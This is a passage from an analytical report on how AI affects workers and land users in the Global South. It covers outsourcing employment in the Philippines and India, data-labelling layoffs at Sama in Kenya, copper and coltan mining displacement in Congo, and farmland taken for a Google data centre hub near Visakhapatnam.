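The revised range is 360,000 to 650,000 jobs below the target. The original plan was to put 54% of the new jobs in the countryside, according to Philstar's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (2022). If rural areas bear the same share of the shortfall, they will miss out on about 190,000 to 350,000 jobs. Most of the shortfall is jobs that would never be created. Only the worst case includes losing existing jobs, about 50,000 nationwide.

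AI does not explain the whole shortfall. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reports that the association blamed both AI and stronger foreign competition. The association's president called the new figures a more "honest" assessment, according to the Inquirer. Punongbayan argues that the cut partly corrects a target that was too ambitious. US proposals to keep call centre work at home could also make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines, even before any becomes law.

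*The Philippine Paradox*, by Nearshore Americas, describes a widening gap between revenue growth and employment growth as firms automate, but its figures show this only in the forecast. In 2023, revenue grew 9.2% and employment 8.2%, a gap of one percentage point. In 2025 they grew 5% and 4.4%, a gap of 0.6 points. The forecast for 2026 is 5.3% and 3.6%, a gap of 1.7 points. Hiring has slowed so far mainly because sales have slowed. AI may have contributed to the slowdown in sales, if clients now handle simple calls themselves or insist on lower prices.

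In a 2024–25 survey by the trade association, reported by Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 8% of firms said AI had eliminated jobs and 13% said it had added them. These are shares of firms, so a call centre that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as one that adds two. The firms also have an interest in reassuring their staff and the government.

The best independent check on these claims is a University of the Philippines study co-written by Macarasig, which compared occupations between 2019 and 2024. Real wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but exposure had no significant link with employment growth or the risk of unemployment. In occupations where AI does little to complement the worker, however, more exposure was linked to slower employment growth and a higher risk of unemployment.

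This fits the idea that AI helps some workers and replaces others, and it suggests that pay can suffer before jobs disappear. But the study period includes the pandemic and only about two years of widely available generative AI. The exposure measure also relies on matching American descriptions of occupations to Philippine ones.

Some job losses may not appear in the totals. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", suspending them for up to six months without dismissing them. Nearshore Americas reports allegations that TTEC, an American outsourcing company, did this to at least 1,500 call centre workers. Former employees told the labour department that the American phone company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. Wipro also put about 400 workers in Cebu on floating status, for alleged poor performance. Neither case is evidence of automation, but the TTEC case, if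 the allegations are right, shows how easily a company can make its staff bear the loss of a contract.

### Why the world total can fall while Manila hires

The Philippines has about 1.6 million of the world's roughly 4 million outsourced customer service workers, or 40%. A 5.3% fall in the total would be about 212,000 jobs. If the Philippines added 60,000 over the same period, the other countries must have lost about 272,000 of their 2.4 million, or 11%. This is only a rough illustration, because Revelio's count may also include companies' in-house call centres.

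Such a shift would make sense if clients are cutting the total number of agents and moving the remaining work to places where experienced workers earn low wages. TP's behaviour is consistent with this. While pursuing its savings programme, it opened its 29th Philippine site, with more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*). Concentrix, a competitor, has announced a site in Quezon City that it expects to create 4,000 jobs.

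The two counts also cover different work and different periods. The growing Philippine segment includes accounting, payroll and other back-office services as well as phone calls, so the number of call centre agents could still be flat or falling. The Philippine figure is for 2025, before Revelio's steepest decline.

Job advertisements seem harder to reconcile with growth. By 2024, advertisements for the two most common outsourcing jobs in the Philippines had fallen to less than half their level of late 2022, while those for shop assistants were higher than before, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. Lower staff turnover may explain part of this. A call centre with 1,000 workers that grows by 4% a year has to hire 440 people if 40% of its staff leave each year, but only 240 if 20% leave. Recruitment falls by almost half, although the call centre grows just as fast. In this example, existing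 workers are safe, but the school leavers who would have filled the vacancies lose out.

### Fewer recruits for the same contract in India

India's technology industry is still growing too. Nasscom, the industry's association, expects revenue of more than $315 billion and a workforce of about 6 million in the 2026 financial year, according to Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. But there are again warning signs in recruitment. Policy Circle reports an October 2025 World Bank finding that, after ChatGPT's release, job listings in South Asia fell by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement.

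The fall in listings is more worrying than the Bank's overall result for countries outside the high-income group, where the effect was small and statistically insignificant. However, listings don't show how many people lost their jobs. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the decline would probably have happened without AI.

In April 2026 the Bank reported slower hiring at South Asian branches of multinational companies and at firms that supply global value chains. Policy Circle argues that these firms can adopt AI quickly because they already have cloud computing and usable data. Weaker foreign demand or new trade barriers would also hurt these firms first, so the slower hiring could be due to either AI or trade.

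A change in how contracts are priced may matter more than any of these numbers. Indian providers traditionally charged for each worker they assigned to a client, but Nasscom says they are moving towards charging for results. If a client pays for 100 software testers and AI lets each do 25% more, 80 could do the job. Under the old kind of contract, a provider that withdraws 20 testers loses a fifth of its revenue from the contract, so it has good reason to keep them. Under a contract for results, it receives the same fee and saves 20 salaries. When the contract comes up for renewal, the client will probably demand some of that saving, and the provider then can't afford to bring the testers back.

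How many programmers AI can replace depends on the kind of software. A Stanford study of 100,000 software engineers, cited by Bjurman Bergman and Wang, found overall productivity gains of 15–20%. Gains reached 35–40% on simple tasks in new projects, but were at most 10% on complex work in old systems. India does a lot of maintenance and testing, which should have given its engineers some protection. But these figures date from 2025, and AI agents have improved so much since then that working on old code probably protects them less now.

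Bjurman Bergman and Wang also report that corporate leaders plan to hire fewer junior staff, including developers. A Stanford study of American payroll data up to June 2026 found the same tendency, according to The Straits Times. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in occupations exposed to AI, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown the cause.

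Weaker recruitment closes off a common route into formal work for Indian graduates. Employers want people who can check AI's output, but testers learn to do that partly by spending a few years on the routine work that AI now does.

### How AI automates the work of training it

AI has also created jobs, including low-paid data work. In *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, Tubaro (2026) says data workers include annotators, who label material for AI to learn from, content moderators, who remove violent or illegal posts, and people who check chatbots' answers. Companies send much of this work to poorer countries to keep wages down.

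Data workers help to automate their own tasks. An annotator might have to draw a box around every pedestrian in 1,000 street photographs. Once a model has been trained on the first few hundred, it can draw the boxes in the rest, and she only corrects its mistakes. Later the model also estimates how likely its boxes are to be correct, and the company shows her only the doubtful cases. If those make up 5% of the photographs, she checks 50 out of every 1,000.

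Medical coding in the Philippines has followed a similar path. Coders translate doctors' notes into standard codes for insurance claims. Firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that AI first suggested codes for people to confirm, and that after six months people had to check only 5% of tasks. Yet some of the firms expected to cut only about 15% of their staff in 2025. The software made fewer mistakes than people did, but its mistakes were more expensive. It handled simple emergency records well but often failed when a patient had seen several doctors over several days.

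Language models can also make judgements that researchers might once have paid data workers to make, but some of this work replaces nobody because it would not have been done without AI. Garg and colleagues got 2.3 million task scores from a language model. Paying people ten cents a score would have cost $230,000, so without AI the researchers would probably have collected far fewer.

As simple labelling disappears, companies need people for harder jobs, such as judging legal or medical answers or moderating posts in languages that AI handles badly. Total demand for data work could grow even as annotators who draw boxes around objects in images lose their income. Nobody has measured the net effect on jobs and income in the Global South. Many data workers are contractors on online platforms, where losing work means only that fewer tasks appear on the screen.

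### The job losses at Sama in Kenya

Automation did not cause the best-documented recent layoffs of data workers. On 16 April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta, the owner of Facebook, had ended a major contract. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of those affected were on the Meta project.

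Meta ended the contract after journalists revealed that its smart glasses were sending private recordings to Nairobi for labelling. HapaKenya (2026) reports that annotators had to view footage of people in the bathroom, bank card details and pornography. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the scandal contributed to Meta's decision.

Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operations, responded that "client programs evolve" and that the company's priority was to support its employees. She said employees received living wages, medical cover and counselling from licensed practitioners, according to TechTrends' *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026).

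In November 2026, Sama told creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

An earlier dispute shows how easily a client can change supplier. Sama had labelled data for Meta since 2017 and moderated its African content from 2019 until 2023, according to Tech-ish. Meta then gave the moderation work to another contractor, Majorel. People in Kenya still did the work, but a group of 184 moderators lost their jobs and sued all three companies. *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023) reports that they accused Sama of dismissing them for organising a union and Majorel of then refusing to consider them for the same jobs.

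Meta's lawyers replied that the moderators were not its employees and that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the case, the legal blog Conflict of Laws reports. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its ruling again. If the moderators win, Sama's liquidation could make it harder to collect money from the company, so payment may depend on the court holding Meta responsible.

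ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* reports that Kenya's data-work industry relies on a handful of large American technology companies. One client's decision can therefore put more than a thousand people out of work at once. When AI takes over more labelling, jobs could disappear just as suddenly, and outsiders might see only that another contract had ended and not know that AI was the reason.

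### How many of these workers are marginalised

A call centre agent in Manila with a formal contract and good English is seldom among the country's poorest people. According to AMRO, a regional economic research organisation, the Philippine outsourcing industry provided 3.8% of the country's jobs in 2024 and had revenue equal to 8.2% of GDP. This suggests that its workers are more productive than most. Software engineers in Bangalore are even less like the landless farmers and informal workers whom the claim about displacement mainly concerns.

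Level 1 agents are closer to the position of marginalised workers. Some barely qualified for the job and lack the schooling to train for a harder one. Women hold about 54% of Philippine outsourcing jobs. Agents have little power to object when their employer puts them on floating status, a temporary layoff without pay. Their pay and contracts still set them apart from marginalised workers, but losing these could push them into informal work.

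Many data workers are legally marginalised even when they are well educated, like the graduates in Madagascar. Tubaro notes that they often have short contracts or none, that they have little social protection, and that women earn less than men. The Kenyan moderators needed an appeal court ruling before they could pursue their claim against the company whose content they had checked.

In Bangladesh, some online workers have much less schooling. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 people who labelled data, designed graphics or did similar work through platforms. Half had no more than a secondary school certificate, and nine had only primary education. Some rented computers in internet cafés and learned from videos in languages they barely understood. Others pretended to be American to get work. Neighbours saw these as prestigious technology jobs, though the pay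 was low and unreliable. The sample is small, and the researchers found some participants through charities and training centres, so it can't show how common such backgrounds are. Only six of the 34 were women.

AI may affect the poorest people most by making it harder for them to get hired. Philippine call centres already turn away about 85% of applicants. As AI takes over the simple calls, the remaining work requires better English and more problem-solving, so applicants from poor rural schools are less likely to be hired.

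## Mining for chips and data centres, and the people who live on the ore

A copper mine has to be where the copper is. If people live or farm on top of the ore, the mine can expand only by displacing them. Servers and robots add to the demand for such mines, but cars, phones and power lines use the same metals, so AI accounts for only part of the displacement.

### What the hardware contains

Copper carries electricity into and around a data centre and helps remove heat. A typical AI training centre outside China contains about 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), so a 100-megawatt centre would contain about 3,900 tonnes. Chips contain very little metal by weight, but they and the parts around them need less common materials such as gallium and tantalum.

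Most of the uses in the table come from *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, a note by The Oregon Group, an investment research firm. The shares for copper, gallium and tantalum are based on 2025 production figures from three US Geological Survey data sheets: *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) and *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026). The cobalt share is for 2024 and comes from IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026). "Congo" here means the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

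| Mineral | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Carries power and heat; winds the motors in robots | Chile (23%), Congo (14%), Peru (12%) |
| Aluminium | Racks, casings, cooling and power lines | Bauxite, mainly from Guinea, Australia and China |
| Silicon | Processors and memory chips | Refineries mainly in China |
| Gallium | Power converters and radio components | China (99%) |
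| Rare earths | Magnets in fans, hard drives and robot motors | Refineries mainly in China |
| Lithium and cobalt | Backup batteries | Lithium: about a quarter from Latin America; cobalt: Congo (76%) |
| Tantalum | Capacitors, which steady the voltage on circuit boards | Congo (52%), Rwanda (16%), Nigeria (16%) |

Robots are still a minor source of demand. A humanoid robot contains 4–8 kg of copper, so a million of them would need at most 8,000 tonnes, or about 0.03% of the world's yearly use. S&P Global calculates that reaching a billion robots by 2040 would take about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year. But forecasts of the number of robots in 2040 range from tens of millions to 10 billion, so the amount of mining they would require is very uncertain.

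### Data centres' share of mineral demand

In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated the amounts of several minerals that new data centres would need in 2030. The Oregon Group reports that these amounts equal about 2% of 2024 world demand for copper, 2% for silicon, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium. The copper comes to 512,000 tonnes. World copper demand will probably have grown by 2030, so the actual share that year would be lower. It would be about 1.6% if demand reaches 33 million tonnes, as S&P Global expects.

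The IEA's page for *Energy and AI* (2025) gives a slightly different figure for gallium, up to 10% of today's supply, possibly because it divides by supply instead of demand. The Oregon Group's copper estimate covers all data centres, including those that stream films and process bank payments, though the note's title attributes the copper to AI.

The agency's more recent work supports much the same conclusion. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the energy sector drove about 75% of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025, mostly through batteries, electric cars, power grids, and wind and solar power. The other quarter came from all other uses, including data centres. The mining news article *Acid test* (2026) reports that the world used almost 28 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and that the agency expects grids, electric vehicles and data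 centres to add about 7 million more by 2040. The 512,000 tonnes would be about 7% of that increase.

Another IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, still projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, close to the 2025 forecast. If the expected amount of computing has hardly changed, the mineral estimates probably still hold too. Cobalt demand may even be lower than it looked, because IEA analysts expect a cobalt-free type of lithium battery to keep spreading.

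S&P Global puts data centres' demand for copper at 1.1 million tonnes in 2025 and 1.8 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is over three times the IEA's and about 6% of current world demand. It is higher partly because S&P includes a share of the copper in the power lines, wind turbines and solar panels that supply data centres. S&P also assumes that a shortage of electricity won't hold back construction, whereas the IEA thinks grid problems could delay about 20% of the capacity planned for 2030.

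These reasons may not explain the whole gap. S&P expects companies to add up to 30 gigawatts of data centres a year, with most types using 30–40 tonnes of copper per megawatt. That would require 0.9–1.2 million tonnes a year for the buildings and their equipment alone, about twice the IEA's total. Google and mining companies including BHP and Rio Tinto supported the study. S&P describes its analysis as independent, but mining companies benefit when investors and governments expect a shortage.

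Data centres will therefore probably need about 2–6% of the world's copper in 2030, only part of it for AI. S&P attributes 58% of data centres' copper that year to centres that train AI models, which would be about 1–4% of world demand. Centres that run finished models would add to AI's share.

### Why the 11% for gallium matters least

Demand for gallium, the largest of the IEA's shares, probably displaces the fewest people. Refineries recover gallium mainly as a by-product of processing bauxite for aluminium, and sometimes from zinc residues. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, according to Schnebele, so a company is unlikely to open a bauxite mine for the gallium.

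If chipmakers want more gallium, refineries could also recover more from the ore they already process, without any new mines. China produced about 900 tonnes in 2025 but had capacity for 1,600. The extra production would change nothing for the villages near the bauxite mines.

The gallium is also worth far less than the copper. Eleven per cent of the gallium that refineries produced in 2024 is about 93 tonnes, worth some $54 million at the average US import price in 2025. The 512,000 tonnes of copper would cost almost $7 billion at mid-2026 prices. The 2% share of copper matters far more for displacement than the 11% share of gallium, because companies dig whole mines for copper but extract gallium from another metal's ore.

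### How many displaced people to attribute to data centres

Suppose a new copper mine displaces 10,000 people. The simplest way to attribute the displacement is to divide it among industries by how much copper they use. If data centres use 2% of the world's copper, they account for 200 of the displaced people, and buildings, cars, power lines and everything else account for the other 9,800. The calculation doesn't depend on who buys this mine's copper, because if a data centre company bought from Chile instead, another customer would take its place.

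Asking how many people would have kept their homes without data centres can give a very different answer. Suppose the mine is profitable only if copper sells for at least $11,000 a tonne. The price would be $10,900 without data centres, but their demand raises it to $11,200. The company opens the mine, and all 10,000 people lose their homes because of data centres. If the mine were profitable at $8,000, it would have opened anyway, and data centres would have displaced nobody, even though they use 2% of the copper.

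Under this second method, several industries can each be responsible for the same loss. If electric cars had raised the price by $1,000, for example, the mine wouldn't have opened without them either. Data centres and electric cars would then each be responsible for all 10,000 people, or 20,000 between them. Shares avoid this double counting, so they are better for deciding how to divide the cost of compensation. The second method is needed to judge whether building fewer data centres would save a village, because it compares what happens with and without them.

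Across many mines, the two methods can give similar totals. Suppose 98 mines of equal output supply everyone else, each has displaced 10,000 people, and data centres then need the output of two more. If two similar mines open, data centres have displaced 20,000 of a million people, or 2%, the same as their share of the output. If higher prices lead other buyers to recycle more or switch to aluminium, perhaps only one mine opens, displacing 10,000 people. If two mines open in crowded places and displace 30,000 people each, the total is 60,000.

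The copper market is tight, so extra demand is more likely to decide whether a project goes ahead. IEA (2026) projects that existing and planned mines will supply about 25% less copper than the world needs from mines in 2035. But *Acid test* notes that a new mine takes around 17 years to go from discovery to production. Companies therefore found the deposits behind today's new mines long before the AI boom. In the near term, AI is more likely to affect displacement by giving companies a reason to expand existing mines.

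### Mines near Indigenous and peasant land

How many people new mines displace depends on where the ore is. *Energy transition minerals and their intersection with land-connected peoples* (Owen, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) maps 5,097 projects for minerals used in clean energy. These include copper, lithium, cobalt, rare earths and bauxite, so the study covers much of what data centres need, although it isn't about AI. Of the projects, 54% were on or near Indigenous peoples' land, 33% were on or near the land of peasants (small farmers and herders), and 69% were on or near at least one of the two.

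"Near" means within 10 km of the project's coordinates, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That is reasonable for a mine such as Kamoa-Kakula in Congo, whose licence covers 397 square kilometres, but generous for the COMMUS mine in the same district, which covers a little over 3 square kilometres. The 10 km radius also allows for errors in the maps.

No complete map of Indigenous land exists, so Owen and colleagues also used climate and population density as clues. They looked for projects in deserts, polar regions and tropical rainforests where the area within 100 km averaged no more than 100 people per square kilometre. This improved their coverage of Latin America and the Pacific, where the existing map had large gaps. Some projects in the 54% may have no Indigenous community nearby, and the method can miss land that nomadic groups use.

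Like the share of jobs exposed to AI, the 54% figure measures potential harm rather than actual losses. About 70% of the projects are at an early stage, and some will never become mines. The study also gives each project equal weight, whether ten people live beside it or 10,000. A quarter of the projects are in the United States and Canada. Some figures for the Global South are higher. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 73% of projects are on or near Indigenous land, and in Africa, 77% are on or near peasant land.

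Of the 3,556 early-stage projects, 68% are on or near Indigenous or peasant land, compared with 73% of the other projects. This counts against the idea that future mines will displace far more people than today's because companies have used up the empty land.

Many people who live near the deposits would struggle to refuse a mine or bargain over its terms. Owen and colleagues rated countries on six measures, including corruption, press freedom and civil liberties. They found that 60% of the projects on or near Indigenous or peasant land were in countries with above-medium risk on most of these measures. These countries also had 83% of the known cobalt reserves and resources on or near such land.

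### Evictions around Kolwezi

Nearly all of Kolwezi, a city on a rich ore deposit in southern Congo, lies within mining concessions. Amnesty International's *Powering Change or Business as Usual?* (2023), researched with the Kolwezi-based Initiative for Good Governance and Human Rights (IBGDH), draws on interviews with 133 affected people around four mines in February and September 2022. The researchers also spoke to officials and company representatives, studied satellite images and revised their findings after the companies replied.

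This method is good for establishing how evictions happened but poor for counting them. The researchers didn't interview a random sample and give no total for people displaced. Both organisations also campaign on the issue. Their cases are most convincing where documents, images or the companies' own statements support what residents said.

The COMMUS mine, which the Chinese company Zijin controls, borders a neighbourhood called Cité Gécamines that had nearly 39,000 residents in 2017. In 2012 city staff began painting red crosses on walls and gates without warning. Zijin acquired its majority stake in 2014, and workers started to restore the disused pit in 2015. In August 2016 an official called residents of Kinkole Avenue to a meeting that same day, where the company's legal representative gave them an agreement to sign. Crispin Mwenda, a resident, recalled that the agreement did not state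 a sum of money and that they weren't allowed to keep a copy.

Fifty-six households left in that first wave, and another wave followed in 2020. COMMUS told the researchers that it had followed Congolese law and that the Kinkole Avenue residents had received over $50,000 each on average. But former residents said they could afford new houses only on the outskirts, where schools, clinics and other services were much worse.

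At $50,000 each, the 56 payments come to $2.8 million. The mine produced more than 128,000 tonnes of copper in 2022, worth about $1.1 billion at that year's average price, or roughly $3 million a day. The company could probably have afforded to pay more, although these figures are revenue, not profit, and it has had to compensate more people since. It told Amnesty International that it was looking to improve how it shares information.

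The worst violence was at Mukumbi, an informal settlement of several thousand people on the Mutoshi concession. Chemaf, a Congolese company with a Dubai-based parent, acquired the lease in 2015. Former residents said presidential guard soldiers burned the settlement in November 2016. Residents said a girl not yet three years old suffered life-changing injuries after soldiers set fire to the house where she was sleeping.

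Chemaf denied any involvement. It said it didn't yet have full access to the site and hadn't heard of Mukumbi until the former residents protested in 2019. In 2022, for lack of evidence, a court cleared the company and a senior manager of deliberately setting fire to houses.

There is strong evidence that the eviction took place. Satellite images show several hundred structures before November 2016 and none afterwards. In a court submission, the accused manager described the burning of inhabited straw huts after people refused to leave. A 2019 settlement stated that Chemaf had evicted the residents without compensation, though the company did not formally admit wrongdoing. It is much less clear who gave the soldiers their orders. Chemaf paid $1.5 million under the settlement, and some people received as little as $300. If there were 3,000 residents, an equal share would have been $500 each.

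At the third site, Eurasian Resources Group's Metalkol, people mainly lost fields and crops. Farmers near the village of Samukonga said they had received between $7 and a few hundred dollars for hectares of cropland, too little to buy similar plots nearby. One described signing for $390 in 2018 at an office full of military officers. The company denied using coercion and said official calculations had set the payments, but in 2020 the provincial governor wrote to it in support of the farmers.

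Another 144 farmers, from Tshamundenda, lost their land in 2020 and got nothing from Metalkol. The company said the mine's previous operator had already paid them, which the farmers denied. The farmers also said soldiers had destroyed their crops without notice, but the company denied that the military was involved. Whoever is right about the earlier payment, the company could have let the farmers harvest first at little cost, which would have saved them a season's food.

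Kamoa-Kakula, the fourth mine, did better at consulting residents. Before moving 45 households in 2017, it held several meetings and asked people what they needed. Amnesty International judged that this consultation met international standards and went beyond what Congolese law then required. But the new houses had no running water, showers or electricity. The primary school didn't open until 2021, and the clinic wasn't finished until 2023. Kamoa argued that it had followed international best practice and that the region lacked electricity. Good consultation evidently didn't guarantee good resettlement, though legal standards should have.

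### Copper, cobalt and Kolwezi since 2023

These mines produce far more copper than cobalt, though people often call them cobalt mines and so link them to batteries. COMMUS produced about 51 tonnes of copper for every tonne of cobalt in 2022, and even at Metalkol the ratio was between four and five to one. AI had little to do with the evictions above. Most took place between 2016 and 2020, before the boom in generative AI, and data centres used only about a quarter as much copper in 2020 as in 2025, according to S&P Global figures. AI could contribute more to future evictions.

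The incentive to expand has grown since the researchers finished their work. Congo mined 3.2 million tonnes of copper in 2025, up from 2.99 million the year before, according to Flanagan. The price of copper passed $14,000 a tonne in May 2026. Companies that focus on copper invested 8% more in 2025, while total investment in critical minerals fell. However, flooding cut Kamoa-Kakula's 2025 output to almost a third below the company's forecast.

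Congo banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. Cobalt shipments fell by almost 80% that year, while copper exports rose by 10%, according to *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends* (2026). The fall in cobalt exports therefore didn't mean less mining. The price of copper matters more to people in Cité Gécamines than the price of cobalt, and demand from data centres, electric cars and power grids helps to raise the copper price.

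### Coltan and flight around Rubaya

At Rubaya, in eastern Congo, thousands of people dig by hand for coltan, the ore of tantalum. The area produces about 15% of the world's tantalum. No company has cleared the land for a modern pit. Most people who fled the surrounding region were escaping armed groups, unlike the people displaced in Kolwezi, who lost their homes and fields to mining projects.

The main armed group is M23, whose leaders say they are defending Congo's Tutsi minority. UN experts have found that Rwanda supports it, which Rwanda denies. M23 captured Rubaya in the spring of 2024, and UN experts estimated later that year that it was collecting at least $800,000 a month from coltan there. The rebels tax each kilogram of ore that diggers sell to traders, and the money helps pay for the war. The fighting drives people from their villages. Some who have lost their fields may have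 to dig for coltan themselves, which would give the rebels more to tax.

The estimate of the rebels' income is plausible. World production was about 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025, according to Friedline, so Rubaya's 15% is 375 tonnes. That equals about 458 tonnes of tantalum oxide, the form that traders price, worth about $82 million at $180 a kilogram. The rebels' $9.6 million a year would be about 12% of that. The ore is worth less at the pit than on the world market, so the rebels probably take a larger share of what diggers and local traders earn.

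Mining revenue from Rubaya can't have started the present war. M23, which first fought in 2012 and 2013, took up arms again in late 2021, more than two years before it captured the mines. By the time it captured them, the fighting had displaced more than a million people. Several causes that don't depend on tantalum contributed to the conflict: disputes over land and citizenship, the weakness of the Congolese army, and Rwanda's hostility to Rwandan rebels based in Congo.

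Mines could still have influenced where M23 fought, since Rubaya was an obvious prize even before the group controlled it. Once M23 held Rubaya, coltan gave it a regular income and a reason not to withdraw. The evidence better supports the view that minerals prolong the war and help fund it than the view that they caused it. If buyers stopped taking Rubaya's coltan, the diggers would lose their living. M23 would lose money too, but it could still tax roads and trade and, if the UN experts are right, count on Rwanda's support.

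In June 2025 Congo and Rwanda signed a US-mediated peace agreement that called for an end to support for armed groups. But M23 still held Rubaya in early 2026. Buyers find it hard to tell which coltan came from Rubaya because attempts to trace the ore have failed.

How much of this is due to AI is even less certain than for copper. Servers contain tantalum capacitors, but so do phones and cars, and aircraft engines use the metal in heat-resistant alloys. To take an invented figure, if data centres bought 5% of the world's tantalum, a proportional share of the rebels' coltan income would be $480,000 a year. Manufacturers could also replace some of the tantalum in capacitors with aluminium, ceramics or niobium, which Friedline lists as substitutes, though these may cost more or work less well.

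The pits themselves are a more immediate danger to the diggers. In late January 2026, during the rainy season, a collapse at Rubaya killed more than 200 people, according to an official in the M23 rebel administration. Further landslides followed, and by mid-March the price of tantalum ore had reached its highest level in over two decades because buyers feared a shortage, according to Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026). Higher prices give diggers a reason to go back into unstable pits and make the mine more valuable for M23 to hold.

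## Land for data centres

A data centre can be built in many places, whereas a mine has to be where the ore is. When people lose land to a data centre, the company or the government could often have chosen another site. Data centres are also more directly linked to AI than copper mines are. Google uses the name "AI hub" for its project near Visakhapatnam, a port city in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, although data centres of this size usually run other services too.

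### What decides the site

A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so developers look for land near high-voltage power lines. The site also needs fibre-optic cables and, unless the servers are air-cooled, a lot of water. Visakhapatnam has all of these, according to BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* (2026). Its power lines serve a big steelworks, and it has a network of reservoirs. Undersea cables from Singapore come ashore there, according to New Vision's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026).

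The land also has to be in one large block. If 300 acres belong to private owners with two acres each, a company has to make 150 purchases, and any owner in the middle can hold out for a high price. A company can deal much more easily with a state that already owns the land or can claim it. In Andhra Pradesh, the state's industrial infrastructure corporation chooses sites, speeds up permits and passes the land to companies.

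Governments also compete for these projects. India's national government offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. Andhra Pradesh has promised the Google project incentives worth more than ₹220 billion (about $2.2 billion at ₹100 to the dollar). The state also gave Google a licence to buy and distribute electricity, the first such licence from an Indian state.

The land a state can hand over quickly is often land that poor people use but do not fully own. BehanBox found projects on plots that governments had granted to Dalit farmers, on lake beds and wetlands, and on public land where people had built informal homes. Owners with full title can refuse to sell or go to court over the price. Families with conditional grants have less bargaining power because officials can tell them the land was never really theirs, and people with no papers have even less. Weak title can also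 keep compensation low, because land that nobody may legally sell has no ordinary market price.

### From 480 acres to 601

Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest about $15 billion over five years in a data centre hub in Vizag, India. Its partners are Adani, one of India's largest conglomerates, and the telecoms company Airtel. The state first allotted 480 acres at three sites, which are listed in The News Minute's *HRF calls Vizag Google-Adani data centre a ‘looming environmental disaster’*. The total later grew to 601.4 acres, according to *What India’s Forest Rights Act Can Teach Us About Data Centers* (Patil, 2026).

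| Site | First allotment (acres) | Later allotment (acres) | Transfer by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 200 | 266.6 | 266.69 acres sold |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 120 | 160 | 160 acres of temple land leased |
| Rambilli | 160 | 174.8 | 159.24 acres sold |
| Total | 480 | 601.4 | 585.9 |

The last column comes from a report in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) on the land registration. The buyers are Adani companies set up for the project.

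The planned capacity has also grown. Google announced a one-gigawatt hub, but the applications for Tarluvada and Rambilli are each for a one-gigawatt centre, and the third site would add 512 megawatts.

### The plots in Tarluvada

Most of the evidence about lost farmland comes from Tarluvada, a village of 632 households at the 2011 census. In the 1970s the state gave landless Dalit families there about two acres each. Relli Ramakrishna, whose family was one of them, said in BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything* that 50 other families received plots. They spent nearly a decade clearing rocks and thickets before they could farm. Pyla Kondamma, a former head of the village council, grew cashews and mangoes on her family's two acres and earned about ₹80,000 an acre each year after expenses. Her family also ate vegetables from the land.

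A 1977 law barred the families from selling or otherwise transferring such plots, so that richer buyers couldn't acquire them. The state still claimed the right to take the land back.

Some reports put the Dalit land the project took at about 200 acres, and others at 110. The lower figure probably covers only plots the state had assigned to farmers, while the higher one adds "encroached" land, which people used without title. The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes* breaks down the 308 acres the state wanted in Tarluvada into 110.61 assigned, 89 encroached, 102 vacant and 7 unclaimed. The assigned and encroached land together come to almost exactly 200 acres. Fifty-one families with two acres each would hold 102 acres, close to the assigned total.

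The number of people affected is less certain than the number of acres. Kondamma said each family now has five or six children who expect a share. If each of the 51 grants supports two parents and five children, about 350 people have lost part of their livelihood. Families who farmed only untitled land would add to that total.

### What the families received

Andhra Pradesh first set a basic rate of ₹1.7 million an acre for assigned land and raised it to ₹2 million after farmers objected. It pays two and a half times that rate, or ₹5 million (about $50,000) an acre. For occupiers missing from the official records, the basic rate rose from ₹850,000 to ₹1 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre*.

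Kondamma said officials later cut the payment from ₹5 million to ₹4 million an acre and promised a fifth of an acre elsewhere to make up the difference. This values the replacement land at the original ₹5 million an acre, so the exchange could be fair if the families get the land. But Bali Venkatrao, who gave up 4.08 acres, had told The Federal in October 2025 that the offer was the full ₹5 million, the extra land and a shop in a new complex.

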